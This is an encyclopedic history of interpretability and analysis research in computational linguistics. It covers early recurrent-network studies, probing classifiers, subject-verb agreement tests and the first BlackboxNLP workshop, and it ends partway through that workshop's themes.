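# Interpretability and analysis research in computational linguistics since 2015

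## The field, its conferences and its models before 2015

Natural language processing (NLP), also known by its older name, computational linguistics, is the engineering and study of computer systems that handle human language. Since about 2015 most new systems have been neural networks. A network develops its own internal encoding of language during training, so its builders do not know beforehand what it will learn or how it will use what it learns. Interpretability and analysis research is the part of NLP that tries to find this out. It began with studies of small networks, and has had a yearly workshop since 2018 and its own subject area at the main conferences since 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) argue in *Mechanistic?* that the newer community of mechanistic interpretability, which sets out to reverse-engineer networks, has often reinvented the older field's methods and repeated its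 arguments. They note that popular guides for newcomers often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022.

The subfield has no sharp boundary. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) include every paper that aims at a deeper understanding of the behaviour or inner workings of NLP models, methods or systems. This covers explanations of single predictions, studies of internal computations, work on what happens during training, and tests of where models break. They acknowledge that nearly every paper contains some analysis, so whether a paper belongs depends on its main contribution. A study of whether an existing translation system's internal vectors encode verb tense would count, but a paper presenting a new translation system with a page of error analysis would not.

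### How the community publishes

Most of the venues belong to the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). By its own account, it was founded in 1962 as the Association for Machine Translation and Computational Linguistics and took its present name in 1968. Its annual summer meeting is also called ACL. Its European, North American and Asia-Pacific chapters (EACL, NAACL and AACL) hold conferences under their own initials, and EMNLP, the conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, is also an ACL conference. Mosbach and colleagues treat ACL and EMNLP as the two leading conferences.

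In NLP, as in most of computer science, researchers publish mainly through conferences. Authors submit a full paper to a track, a subject area with its own reviewers, such as machine translation or parsing. The list of tracks therefore reflects fairly well what the community regards as a subject. Track names changed so much between 2018 and 2023 that Mosbach and colleagues had to map them onto 27 standard labels. The classifier they trained to predict a paper's track from its title and abstract reached an F1 score of only 0.61 (1 is perfect), even after they merged the hardest tracks into "Other". Many papers could plausibly have gone to several tracks. Before 2020, an analysis paper had to go to a track meant for something else, and Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many people who did this work struggled to find an audience.

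Workshops are small meetings that run alongside a conference, and volunteers organise each one around a single theme. They give researchers a place to meet when their topic has no track at the main conference. *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, 2019) describes BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing neural networks that started this way at EMNLP in 2018.

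ACL also has two journals. It has published the older one, *Computational Linguistics*, through MIT Press since 1988. The first volume of *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* (TACL) dates from 2013. According to TACL's *About the Journal*, it takes conference-length papers, reviews them as a journal does, with the option of "revise and resubmit", and lets authors present accepted work at the ACL conferences.

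### Features that people chose, vectors that networks learn

A part-of-speech tagger is a program that labels each word of a sentence as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. English words ending in *-ing* are a good test of a tagger. Manning (2015), in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, gives examples where such a word is a noun ("the opening of the store"), a verb ("she is eating dinner"), an adjective ("an unassuming man") and a preposition ("concerning your point").

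In a feature-based system the designer first writes down properties that might help: the word ends in *-ing*, the previous word is *the*, the next word is *of*. Training on hand-labelled sentences then sets a weight $w_{t,i}$ for each tag $t$ and feature $i$. To tag a word, the program adds up the weights of the features present and turns the totals into probabilities:

$$s(t) = \sum_i w_{t,i} f_i, \qquad p(t) = \frac{e^{s(t)}}{\sum_{t'} e^{s(t')}}$$

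Here $f_i$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In a made-up example, "ends in *-ing*" has a weight of 0.5 for the noun tag and 1.5 for the verb tag, while "previous word is *the*" has 2.0 for noun and −1.0 for verb. With only these features, *opening* in "the opening" scores 2.5 as a noun and 0.5 as a verb, so noun is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. In Samuel Butler's "the getting the gold into Erewhon", another of Manning's examples, *getting* receives the same scores, although it takes a direct object as a verb does. The designer can see that the 2.0 weight on *the* causes this and can add a feature to deal with it.

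The features had names, but there were limits to how readable the models were. Belinkov and Glass (2018) write in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that one could in theory inspect how important each feature was to a model, but they doubt how feasible this was for, say, a support vector machine, a classifier that may work with a very large number of dimensions at once.

A neural tagger starts from the same labelled sentences but has no list of features. It turns each word into a vector, a list of perhaps a hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions to produce a score for each tag. Training adjusts the word vectors and the weights together. The vector that the network computes for a word at some layer is its representation of that word. Having *the* before *opening* probably affects the representation of *opening*,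 but that information may be spread over many numbers, with no single one standing for "previous word is *the*".

Replacing hand-designed features with learned vectors has a linguistic attraction as well as an engineering one. Manning points out that *-ing* words can really be part noun and part verb, with gradual differences in speakers' judgements, and a vector can represent a position between two categories in a way that a label cannot. But the designer no longer has a list of the features the model uses. Belinkov and Glass observe that much of the analysis work tries to discover how the linguistic concepts that once served as features are represented in networks, so the old features more or less became the new research questions.

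### The basic model types

A word embedding is a vector for a word, learned so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. Word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released in 2013, made embeddings popular. It learns from plain text by predicting words from their neighbours. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Manning reports that Yoon Kim and colleagues used this measure on vectors trained on texts from successive years and found that *cell* moved rapidly around 2000 from near *closet* and *dungeon* to near *phone* and *cordless*.

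Language modelling is the task of predicting the next word from the words before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive words gives the probability of a whole text, $p(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$. Older models relied on counts of short word sequences, since most longer sequences never occur in the training text. The task needs no hand-labelling, which made it very important later.

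A recurrent neural network reads one word at a time and updates a vector, called the hidden state, using the new word and the previous hidden state: $h_t = f(Wx_t + Uh_{t-1})$. In practice, plain recurrent networks lose information over long stretches. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, adds gates, which are learned multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old content the network keeps at each step.

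Attention came from machine translation. Early neural translators encoded the whole source sentence as one vector. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues (2014) instead had the network compute, for each output word, a set of weights over the source words and take the weighted average of their vectors. These weights can be displayed as a grid. Belinkov and Glass reproduce the best-known example, in which the grid shows how the word order changes when "European Economic Area" is translated into French. Such a grid appears to explain the model's output without a separate method of analysis, and researchers later argued at length about whether it does.

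The transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, drops recurrence and relies on attention throughout. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, each computing how much every word should draw on the others, and a separate code marks each word's position in the sentence. Pre-training followed by fine-tuning came soon afterwards. Researchers train one large network on a task such as language modelling over large amounts of raw text, then continue training it on a smaller labelled set for a specific task. BERT, a transformer from Google, made this method standard from late 2018.

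### Progress by architecture, as it felt from inside

Between roughly 2014 and 2017, the typical paper proposed a new network architecture, trained it on a standard benchmark and reported a higher score. In Manning's account, the researcher defines an architecture and a loss function (the quantity that training reduces), and training then determines the parameters and representations. This helps explain the pattern, since it makes the architecture the obvious thing to vary. Belinkov and Glass write of a "myriad" of new architectures, and Manning of an "over-focus on numbers" at recent ACL conferences. These accounts agree, but they are insiders' impressions rather than counts of papers.

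Manning made this complaint as president of the ACL and a co-creator of GloVe, one of the most popular sets of word embeddings. In the essay, which covers part of his 2015 presidential address, he compared deep learning to a tsunami that had hit the major NLP conferences with full force that year. At a machine learning workshop in Lille that summer, Neil Lawrence had called NLP "a rabbit in the headlights of the Deep Learning machine". Geoffrey Hinton had said he would be disappointed if, within five years, no system could watch a video and tell a story about what happened.

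Manning advised the field not to panic. He wrote that the gains in language had so far been modest compared with the sudden 25 or 50 per cent cuts in error in speech and vision, and that they came mostly from word vectors and hardly at all from depth. He thought this might well remain so, but transformers soon took over the rankings on the standard tasks. His other argument has held up better. He said that NLP is the science of a domain, whose problems remain whatever the best learning method is. He urged colleagues to spend less effort on benchmark scores and to return to the cognitive and linguistic questions that had drawn people to neural networks in the 1980s. Outside engineering, a linguist reported with some surprise in *Never thought I would say this* (2015), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, that he liked what he had read.

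Alishahi and colleagues write that the improvements in accuracy typically made systems harder to understand. According to Belinkov and Glass, some researchers responded by trying to build linguistic knowledge back into the networks, while others studied the networks without changing them.

### Earlier attempts to open the box

In the 1990s, machine learning researchers were already trying to make neural networks interpretable through rule extraction, which turns a trained network into something a person can read. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* derived if-then rules. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a network and grows a decision tree to approximate its outputs. By 1995 there was enough of this work for a review, Andrews, Diederich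 and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*. Craven and Shavlik judged their trees partly by fidelity, meaning how closely a tree's outputs matched the network's, but a tree can produce the same outputs as a network through quite different steps.

In *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), Jeffrey Elman, a cognitive scientist in San Diego, examined a network's internal states to see whether it could learn word classes from word order alone. He generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words from a vocabulary of 29 and trained a small recurrent network to predict each next word. Every word entered as a vector with a single 1 in its own position, so the input gave no information about similarities between words such as *cat* and *mouse*. After six passes through the data, the network's outputs were close to the true probabilities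 of the possible next words, with a mean cosine of 0.916. Elman then froze the weights, ran the text through once more, saved the 150 hidden values at each word and averaged them over all occurrences of that word. When he clustered the 29 averages, nouns separated from verbs, animate nouns from inanimate ones, and verbs that need an object from verbs that don't take one.

A footnote records Tony Plate's warning that averaging the hidden states was dangerous. A hidden state depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class tend to follow the same kinds of words. Their averages could therefore look alike whatever the network had learned. A similar concern returned once probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a representation, came into wide use.

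The following year, Elman turned to grammar in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure* (1991). He complained of a tendency to assume that "distributed" entails "unanalyzable". His new training sentences contained relative clauses, so a subject could be far from its verb, as in "boys who Mary chases feed cats". The network got the plural *feed* right despite the singular *Mary* in between. To see how, Elman used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and followed the hidden state word by word through "boy who boys chase chases boy" and "boys who boys chase chase boy". Along the second component, the two paths separated at the first noun, stayed apart through the identical relative clause, and came together at the main verb, where the subject's number stopped mattering. The encoding degraded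 after about three levels of embedding.

Elman also noticed that his network kept successive relative clauses distinct even where the prediction task did not require this. He linked this to a result in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988), which found that when the same kind of network processed strings from a simple artificial grammar, its hidden states recorded the entire path through the grammar. Elman commented that the network did not use the extra information for its task. A clustering or a component plot would still display that information.

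## First studies of what recurrent networks learn, 2015 to 2018

Elman could inspect his networks closely because they were small and trained on sentences he had generated. By 2015, many recurrent networks were LSTMs with hundreds of units per layer, trained on large collections of real text. Several groups asked Elman's questions about these larger models. They began much as he had, by running text through a trained network and examining its internal activations.

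### Cells that track quotes, and words that sway a prediction

Besides its hidden state $h_t$, an LSTM maintains a memory vector $c_t$, whose entries researchers call cells. It updates both at every step:

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g, \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, $g$ is the new content, and $f$, $i$ and $o$ are the gates. A cell with $f$ near 1 and $i$ near 0 holds its value, so in principle a cell could switch on at an opening quotation mark and stay on until the closing one. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) looked for such cells in networks trained on real text.

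Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained language models to predict the next character instead of the next word, some on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux kernel. They then coloured each character in stretches of text by the value of a single cell. One cell started high at the beginning of each line and decayed with every character until the next line break, so it worked as a counter of line length. Others switched on inside quotation marks, inside comments in the code, or more strongly as the code's indentation deepened. During training the error signal travelled back through only 100 characters, yet a quote cell stayed on through a passage of about 230. The researchers guessed that such cells develop on short quotations and then generalise to longer ones.

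The examples were selected cells on selected passages, and the paper didn't report how many cells were interpretable. As a quantitative check, it compared the LSTM with an n-gram model that uses only the previous 20 characters, and so cannot connect a closing brace in the code with an opening brace 50 characters earlier. The LSTM hardly beat this model when the two braces were within 20 characters of each other. Its advantage grew for distances up to about 60 characters and then slowly shrank. This is good evidence that the LSTM used distant context, but it doesn't show which cells were responsible.

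Karpathy and colleagues also sorted the errors on *War and Peace*, counting an error whenever the model gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. Their best LSTM made about 44,000 fewer errors than one with a twenty-sixth of its parameters. A model using only the last few characters could have avoided about 36,000 of those errors. They took this as a hint that larger models might not be enough and that the field might need better architectures. Their analysis was still meant to help build better models, and they recommended the breakdown for finding where a new architecture's gains come from.

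In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied networks that label sentences from very negative to very positive. When they plotted the vectors of short phrases, "not good" was among the negative words, but "not bad" was also closer to the negative words than to the positive ones. Linguists had long described this asymmetry. The network had evidently not learned a single fixed operation for *not*.

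They also borrowed a measure of salience from computer vision. If $e$ is the embedding of an input word and $S_c(e)$ the network's score for class $c$, then close to $e$ the score behaves roughly like a linear function:

$$S_c(e) \approx w^{\top} e + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial e}, \qquad \text{salience} = |w|$$

If the derivative for one dimension is 0.5, raising the value of that dimension by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. In "I hate the movie", all three networks that Li and colleagues compared had their highest salience on *hate*. But the measure can mislead. For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the plain recurrent network's salience fell entirely on the second clause. The network still correctly classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified "though the plot is interesting" on its own as positive. The first clause must therefore have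 decided the outcome, despite having almost no salience. Li and colleagues suggested that a first derivative may be too rough an approximation for a highly non-linear function.

### Training a classifier on the vectors

A cell that tracks quotations is easy to check against the quotation marks in the text. Grammatical categories are harder to check because the text doesn't mark them and a network may spread them over many units. *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for browsing hidden states, notes that recurrent networks could match quotes and count parentheses, but that it was unclear whether they discovered phrases or grammar.

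Probing replaces the human eye with a classifier. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the model on its own task, such as translation, and freeze its weights.
2. Run labelled sentences through it and save the vector for each word or sentence.
3. Train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the saved vector.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new examples and compare it with a baseline, such as always choosing the most frequent label.

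Write $\mathrm{ENC}_i(s)$ for the frozen model's vector for word $i$ of sentence $s$, and $y_i$ for the label. Step 3 then looks for the probe weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{s,i} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid \mathrm{ENC}_i(s)\big)$$

Training changes only $\theta$, so any information the probe extracts about a particular sentence must come from the vector. The baseline matters because the probe can also learn general regularities from its training examples.

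Several groups arrived at this idea within about two years. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, complained that researchers judged word embeddings on a narrow set of tasks, mainly word similarity, and only in English. He proposed a multilingual evaluation that would also reveal something about the structure of the embedding space. According to a replication on notebook.community, he trained a linear classifier to predict syntactic features from a word's vector. Most embedding methods did about equally well, and those that learn from grammatical dependencies did better. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, wrote of "probing" sentence vectors for specific information about meaning, using sentence sets they constructed for the purpose. The method's other name, "diagnostic classifiers", comes from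 *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017), in which Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema proposed the method for networks with too many dimensions to visualise.

In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) explicitly stated the premise that if one cannot train a classifier to predict a property from a vector, the vector does not encode that property, or at least not usefully. They compared two ways of turning a sentence into one vector. The simpler method averages the word2vec vectors of the sentence's words. The other uses an LSTM autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses the sentence into a vector and a decoder network reconstructs the sentence from it. Using 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, they probed both kinds of vector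 for the sentence's length, words and word order.

For sentence length, the probe chose among eight ranges, and always choosing the most common would have been right 20.1% of the time. The probe reached 82 to 87% accuracy on LSTM vectors with enough dimensions and 45 to 65% on averaged word vectors. The second result surprised the authors, because dividing by the number of words ought to remove information about length. Accuracy fell only slightly when they replaced every word with a random one, so words that favour long sentences did not explain the result. The explanation was the norm of the averaged vector, which tends to shrink as sentences get longer. Suppose the $N$ word vectors are independent random draws, with $k$ components of mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Each component of their average then has variance $\sigma^2/N$, and the expected squared norm of the average is $k\sigma^2/N$.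 Under these assumptions, an average of 20 word vectors typically has half the norm of an average of 5, and a probe can learn to infer sentence length from this difference.

In the word-content task, the probe received a sentence vector and a word vector and predicted whether the word occurred in the sentence. The low-dimensional averages gave much higher accuracy than the LSTM vectors. The word-order task added a second word vector, and the probe predicted which of the two words came first. Compared with a chance accuracy of 50%, the probe reached 91% with the largest LSTM vectors and 70% with the averages, even though averaging discards word order.

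To explain the 70% accuracy, Adi and colleagues removed the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two word vectors alone. Accuracy changed by only about 3 points for the averaged vectors but dropped considerably for the LSTM. The probe had therefore reached most of the 70% by learning which words tend to precede others in English. Without this control, one might have concluded that averaged vectors encode word order. Later critics raised the same concern using further baselines, including networks with random weights.

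In another control, they shuffled the words of each sentence. The probes did about as well on the LSTM encoder's vectors as before, but the decoder did much worse at reconstructing the shuffled sentences. Its score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference text, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. Most of what the autoencoder had learned about English in particular seems to have been in the decoder, which people discard when they reuse such networks to produce sentence vectors.

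### Probes inside translation systems

Machine translation was a more practical subject for the method, because translation networks produce mostly grammatical output without being taught grammar. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) asked whether the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, learns syntax. They reported which kinds of structure it had learned and which it had not. *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020) cites them for the finding that such encoders hold even full parses of the source sentence.

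In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) studied word structure, which matters most in languages such as Arabic that express much of their grammar through prefixes and suffixes. They trained two-layer LSTM translators on TED talks, froze them, and then trained probes, small networks with one hidden layer, to predict each word's part of speech or full morphological tag. A linear probe gave lower scores but similar trends.

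They first compared encoders that treat each word as an indivisible symbol with encoders that build a word's vector from its letters. On hand-annotated Arabic, probes on the Arabic-to-English encoder tagged 80.3% of words correctly with word-based vectors and 93.7% with letter-based ones. For German, the figures were 87.7% and 94.6%. The gain was greatest for words the translator had never seen in training. In the Arabic-to-Hebrew system, accuracy rose by 37.6 points for those words and 14.3 points overall. The probe's tagging errors help explain the gain. With word-based vectors, it often missed the Arabic definite article, a prefix *al-* that a model can easily learn from letters. Letter-based vectors also improved translation, raising the Arabic-to-English BLEU score from 24.7 to 28.4.

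In every language pair, vectors from the first layer allowed better tagging than vectors from the second, even though adding the second layer improved translation. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers represent word structure while higher ones focus on meaning. Their experiments support the claim about word structure much better than the one about meaning, which none of their probes tested.

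They also varied the language that the system translates into, keeping the Arabic training sentences the same. Translating into English gave the best Arabic vectors, German came next and Hebrew last, although one might expect Hebrew, whose word structure is as rich as that of Arabic, to force the encoder to learn more about Arabic morphology than English does. The English system was also the best translator, so perhaps better translation goes with better vectors. To test this, they trained a network to reproduce its Arabic input. It did so almost perfectly, but its vectors were worse for tagging than those of the translation systems. They took this to mean that a better system learns more informative vectors, but only if it has to translate rather than copy.

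These probes each had their own data and tasks. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, assembled ten probing tasks for simple linguistic features and applied them to three encoders trained in eight different ways. Researchers had previously compared sentence vectors mostly by using them in larger applications such as sentiment classification. Conneau and colleagues pointed out that these applications are too complex for a good score to show what information the vectors contain.

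### The agreement test

Psycholinguists cannot observe a speaker's grammar directly, so they have long relied on carefully chosen sentences. Speakers sometimes make a verb agree with a nearby noun instead of its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet is on the table". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, turned this kind of error into a test for networks. Linguists regard English subject-verb agreement as evidence that sentences have a hierarchical structure, because the verb's form depends on which noun is the subject and any number of words can separate the two.

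The paper calls a noun an agreement attractor if it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject, like *cabinet* in "The keys to the cabinet". After reading these five words, a network has to predict whether the coming verb is singular or plural. Copying the number of the latest noun would wrongly give "singular", so the network must retain the number of *keys* after reading *cabinet*. In the version with explicit supervision, a logistic regression converts the final hidden state $h_5$ into the probability of a plural verb, $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w \cdot h_5 + b)})$, and training pushes this towards 1 because the real sentence continued with a plural verb.

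A language model never receives the label "plural", so the test compares the probabilities it gives to two possible continuations:

$$P(\textit{are} \mid \textit{The keys to the cabinet}) > P(\textit{is} \mid \textit{The keys to the cabinet})$$

If a model gave *are* a probability of 0.04 and *is* 0.06 (made-up numbers) where *are* is correct, it would fail, regardless of its predictions for other words. The two continuations form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, only one of which is acceptable. This kind of test uses only the model's outputs.

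Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million test and training cases from Wikipedia. They needed no hand annotation because each sentence's verb supplies the answer. An LSTM with 50 hidden units, trained on the number task, erred in only 0.83% of cases, but a network that received only the common nouns of each sentence erred in just 4.2%. Since the sequence of nouns is enough to predict the answer in most sentences, the LSTM's low error rate did not show that it had learned the rule. Linzen and colleagues therefore sorted the cases by number of attractors, counting only sentences in which all the intervening nouns had the same number.

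| Error rate | All cases | One attractor | Four attractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM trained on verb number | 0.83% | 4.1% | 17.6% |
| LSTM language model of the same size | 6.78% | 32.6% (sample) | worse than chance |
| Google's large language model | not tested | 28.5% (sample) | worse than always choosing singular |

With four attractors, the nouns-only baseline erred in up to 84% of cases and the supervised network in 17.6%, so the network must have used the other words. Function words seem to have mattered a great deal. When a relative clause contained a single attractor, the error rate was 9.9% if a word such as *that* introduced the clause and 25% if no such word did, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". Other errors came from ambiguous words. In "The ship that the player drives has a very high speed", the network predicted a plural verb, perhaps because *drives* can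 also be a plural noun.

"Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies" (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) also compared forms of supervision. A network trained on whole sentences labeled only "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" erred in 2.5% of cases. The language model did far worse. To address the objection that it was too small for its harder task, the researchers also tested Google's publicly available language model, which had 1.04 billion parameters, almost 2,000 times as many, and had been trained on a billion words. It erred nearly as often when a single attractor, a noun that differs in number from the subject, came between the subject and the verb. Linzen and his colleagues concluded that LSTMs can learn to approximate grammatical structure if trained on it directly, but that predicting the next word is not a sufficient training signal on its own. They thought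 this limited the LSTM's plausibility as a model of how children learn language.

Linzen and colleagues also plotted single units, as Karpathy's group had done. In "the toys of the boys", one unit tracked the grammatical number of *toys*. In "the toys that the boys", it reset at *that* and switched to tracking *boys*, the subject of the next verb. When the researchers lengthened the clause to "the houses that the man from the office across the street", the unit gradually lost this state, and the network's prediction was wrong.

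### Nonsense sentences in four languages

Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), including Linzen, re-examined the evidence against language models in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They first made the test stricter. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", a network might choose the plural verb because it associates barking with dogs, without any grasp of the syntax. The paper's title alludes to Chomsky's "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", which is grammatical but meaningless. To remove such cues, they took real sentences from treebanks (collections of parsed text) and replaced each content word with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". At least three words separated the two agreeing words.

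They trained LSTM language models on Wikipedia text in Italian, English, Hebrew and Russian, with 90 million words per language, and compared them with an n-gram model limited to five-word sequences. The table gives accuracies on original and nonsense sentences; random guessing would score 50%.

| | Italian | English | Hebrew | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-gram, original | 63.9% | 63.4% | 72.1% | 73.5% |
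| n-gram, nonsense | 52.8% | 43.4% | 61.7% | 56.8% |
| LSTM, original | 92.1% | 81.0% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| LSTM, nonsense | 85.5% | 74.1% | 80.8% | 88.8% |

Native Italian speakers were also given the same choices online. They scored 94.5% on the original sentences and 88.4% on the nonsense ones, a drop about as large as the network's. The network tended to be more confident on sentences that people found easier. Among the 68 model variants trained for each language, those that were better at predicting words in general were also better at agreement.

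The English evidence is thinner than these averages suggest, because it rests on 41 original sentences and two constructions. In the construction closest to Linzen's test, where a clause separates subject and verb, English accuracy fell from 89.6% on the original sentences to 68.7% on nonsense sentences. Hebrew showed a similar drop, while Italian accuracy barely changed, from 93.3 to 92.5%. So in English and Hebrew the network may well have relied on meaning or familiar word combinations in the construction that had started the debate. Gulordava and colleagues suspected that a language model benefits less from tracking syntax in English, because English marks agreement sparsely and many of its word forms are ambiguous.

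The new English language model directly challenged the 2016 conclusion on Linzen's own test set, where it greatly outperformed Google's model and came close to the network with explicit supervision. The researchers attributed this to careful tuning but left open which differences between the models were responsible. The 2016 error rates still stand for the models that produced them, but the general claim that training on next-word prediction is insufficient does not. The failure of two language models could not prove that claim, and one success was enough to count against it.

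### What the authors concluded

Gulordava and colleagues tentatively concluded that language models can construct abstract grammatical representations, and that raw text contains enough information for a system with no built-in bias towards syntax to learn some of them. This conclusion goes slightly beyond their data. High accuracy on nonsense sentences rules out explanations that depend on what the words mean, but a behavioural test shows only which distinctions a model makes within the range of sentences tested, not how the network represents them internally.

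Belinkov and colleagues expected their results to help engineers, for instance by suggesting that a system learn translation and morphology together. Their probes show that a simple classifier can extract part-of-speech information from a translation system's vectors. They do not establish whether the system uses that information when it chooses its output words. Elman's earlier network, for example, had kept relative clauses distinct even where its task did not require it.

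Karpathy and colleagues claimed that LSTMs learn powerful and often interpretable long-range interactions. A coloured printout of a cell's activity proves that a cell with that pattern exists, which theory alone had not settled, but it doesn't show whether other cells carry the same information or whether the network would still close its quotations without that cell. Salience comes closer to measuring what the network uses, since it estimates how the output responds to a small change in the input, but Li and colleagues had themselves found a sentence where it pointed to the wrong clause. None of these experiments changed a value in the hidden state to see whether the output changed, which is necessary to find out whether the network uses that value.

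## From scattered papers to a workshop and a survey, 2016 to 2019

A paper on an experiment that changed the hidden state won the best paper award at the first BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2018. Before then, analysis papers had appeared in many venues. Linzen's agreement study was published in TACL, the sentence probing work by Adi's group at the machine learning conference ICLR, and Hupkes's paper on diagnostic classifiers in a general artificial intelligence journal. Other papers went to workshops on neighbouring topics.

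### Neighbouring workshops

ACL 2016 in Berlin hosted two of these workshops on consecutive days. RepL4NLP, held on 11 August, was about learning representations. Its organisers wrote in the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Representation Learning for NLP* (2016) that they wanted to continue a series of workshops on vector models of meaning, and they invited recent advances of any kind. Most of the papers proposed or improved a model, but the first in the volume, by Leila Arras and colleagues, is about explaining the predictions of non-linear classifiers.

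RepEval, on 12 August, was closer to analysis because it was about how to judge representations. In *CfP*, the workshop's call for papers, Levy (2016) complained that existing tests of word and sentence vectors mainly measured word similarity and missed many linguistic properties that applications need. He and his six co-organisers asked for papers of two to four pages in two tracks. Analysis papers were to examine the strengths and weaknesses of existing tests, including mistakes in how the datasets were built. Proposals were to describe a new test with about five to ten examples and state which application it stood in for and which properties it captured. The organisers published the analysis papers first so that the proposers could draw on them, and Facebook paid for turning the two best proposals into full datasets. The ACL's online archive lists 26 papers under *Workshop on Evaluating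 Vector-Space Representations for NLP (2016)*, including "Intrinsic Evaluation of Word Vectors Fails to Predict Extrinsic Performance". The paper in which Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik "probed" sentence vectors also appeared at RepEval.

A year later, at EMNLP in Copenhagen, Ettinger helped organise a workshop with a contest called "Build It, Break It". In *Workshop on Building Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Bender, Daumé and colleagues, 2017), the organisers wrote that NLP systems typically fail outside the conditions of their training data, and that "we have little idea what exactly those conditions are". They hoped linguists could help find out. As Cho (2017) explains in *Strawman*, builders had to supply a program that labels the sentiment of sentences, and breakers had to find pairs of minimally different sentences that would defeat it. An invented example is the pair "The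 plot is highly original" and "The plot is hardly original", which would defeat a program that called both positive because of the word *original*. The workshop accepted nine of the 13 papers it received, and only four of the nine described entries to the contest.

Many of the same people took part in all these events. Kyunghyun Cho helped organise both Berlin workshops, entered the 2017 contest and later reviewed for BlackboxNLP. Grzegorz Chrupała gave an invited talk in Copenhagen, where Tal Linzen was on the programme committee. The following year, Chrupała and Linzen founded BlackboxNLP with Afra Alishahi.

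Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that many of these researchers struggled to find an audience. They give no figures for rejected papers, and several of the best-known studies had appeared in leading venues. But the BlackboxNLP organisers gave a similar impression at the time. In their report on the first workshop, Alishahi and colleagues wrote that analysis needed more rigorous evaluation to "become accepted as part of mainstream NLP", which implies that they didn't think it had been accepted yet.

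### Brussels, 1 November 2018

The first BlackboxNLP took place at EMNLP in Brussels. Linzen, then at Johns Hopkins University, and Chrupała and Alishahi, then at Tilburg University, wrote in the introduction to *The 2018 EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP* (2018) that they wanted to bring together people "attempting to peek inside the neural network black box", with ideas from machine learning, psychology, linguistics and neuroscience. They thanked their reviewers for handling more submissions than anyone had expected, 76 according to the introduction and 75 according to the later report by Alishahi and colleagues. More than 600 people at EMNLP signed up to attend.

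The programme had three keynotes, eight talks and 47 posters. The table of contents lists 33 full papers and 23 extended abstracts, one more than the talks and posters combined. On either count, the organisers accepted almost three quarters of what they received. A high acceptance rate is normal for a workshop meant to bring people together, but it also means that the size of the programme is better evidence of interest in the subject than of the quality of the work.

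In the keynotes, Yoav Goldberg spoke about attempts to find out what recurrent networks encode and what they can represent. Graham Neubig presented networks with linguistic structure, such as parts of speech or trees, built in as hidden variables. Leila Wehbe, who studies language in the brain, described how awkward it is to use one black box, a neural network, to study another, the brain.

### Four kinds of work

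Alishahi and colleagues sorted the contributions into four themes. In one, researchers changed a model's input and measured the effect on its performance. *Nightmare at test time* (Søgaard, de Lhoneux and Augenstein, 2018) tested dependency parsers, programs that work out which word in a sentence depends on which, on text with missing or unusual punctuation. The performance of neural parsers tended to drop more than that of older ones. Neural parsers trained without any punctuation did better than all the standard parsers wherever the punctuation was nonstandard. The standard parsers evidently relied on commas and full stops as a shortcut to sentence structure. Most of the test text was artificially corrupted, which isolates the effect of punctuation but makes it harder to say how often the problem arises in practice. The researchers also found effects on text from other domains.

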